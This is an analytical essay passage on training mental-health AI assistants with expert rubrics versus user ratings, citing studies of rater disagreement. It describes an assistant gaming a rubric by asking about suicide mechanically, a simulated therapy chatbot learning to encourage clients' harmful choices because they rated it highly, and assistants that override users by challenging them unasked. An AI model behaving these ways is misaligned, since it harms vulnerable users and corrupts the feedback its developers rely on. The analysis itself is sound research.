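A rubric of expert criteria can cover things that clients have no reason to notice, such as whether a counsellor asked about suicide. A clinician or an AI model checks each reply against the rubric, and the reward can be the share of criteria met, alone or combined with the user's rating. This works only if clinicians agree on what meets a criterion.

Three psychiatrists scored AI replies for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* and often disagreed, although they used the same calibrated rubric. Their reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

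Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical priorities (immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, and the person's cultural background), not because they were careless. Averaging their scores hides these differences. Suppose one expert gives 5 to a reply that sends a suicidal client straight to emergency services and 2 to a reply that first explores the client's feelings, and another does the reverse. Both replies average 3.5, although each expert considers one of them excellent. A reply that does a little of each and gets 4 from both would score higher, even if neither expert would choose that approach with a real client.

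Raters agree more on narrower questions, but they still disagree on some. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether medical AI replies met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most often about whether a reply sought enough context (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%). Only 2.4% of the variation in judgements came from some physicians being stricter than others, so adjusting for strict raters would help very little. About 82% of the variation was specific to the case or unexplained.

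Better information might reduce disagreement among physicians somewhat. Their odds of disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question was uncertain. However, missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. AI graders make rubrics cheaper to apply but don't resolve these disagreements. On the same data, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

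A rubric can also reward an assistant for following it mechanically. The assistant could ask about suicide in every conversation to satisfy a criterion, which might alarm a client who came to talk about exam stress. The client's rating could reveal that problem when the rubric doesn't.

### The case for keeping ratings

Ratings cost so little to collect that developers can gather far more of them than experts could produce. The three psychiatrists produced 1,080 sets of scores, while Meta's team assembled a million examples from hearts. The larger supply lets a developer study uncommon situations that a small expert sample would miss, though it doesn't make the ratings valid.

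Client ratings come from the person the conversation is supposed to help. A clinician who reads a transcript can't know that a suggestion was impossible on the client's income or that a phrase sounded like something an abusive parent used to say. Ratings also carry some information about benefit, since psychotherapy clients who were more satisfied tended to improve more. On Claude.ai, people gave fewer thumbs-up to conversations that had led them to act in ways they regretted.

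Ratings also reflect some bad conduct, but the link was weak on 7 Cups, where one inappropriate message lowers the predicted chance of a good rating only from about 79% to 78%. Some of the most offended clients may have left without rating, so the average may understate how clients react to serious misconduct, and a service still needs a separate way to report it.

The strongest evidence against using ratings as a reward concerns people who like harmful replies. In the simulated therapy chatbot experiment, approval from 2% of clients was enough to teach the chatbot to encourage their harmful choices. Correcting the ratings for length or leniency wouldn't have prevented this, because those clients did like the replies they rated highly.

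Developers can do harm by overriding what users say they want. Some users want comfort before advice, and others have already thought about a decision and only want help carrying it out. An assistant that keeps challenging them puts its developer's idea of a good life above their own. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance and make people disengage, in which case even good advice doesn't help them.

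The paper proposes an optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them like a coach. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement briefly, and the user could overrule it. This respects people's choices better than a hidden penalty on agreement, though those who most need a challenge may be the least likely to choose the coaching option. The paper does not test whether people would use such a mode or benefit from it.
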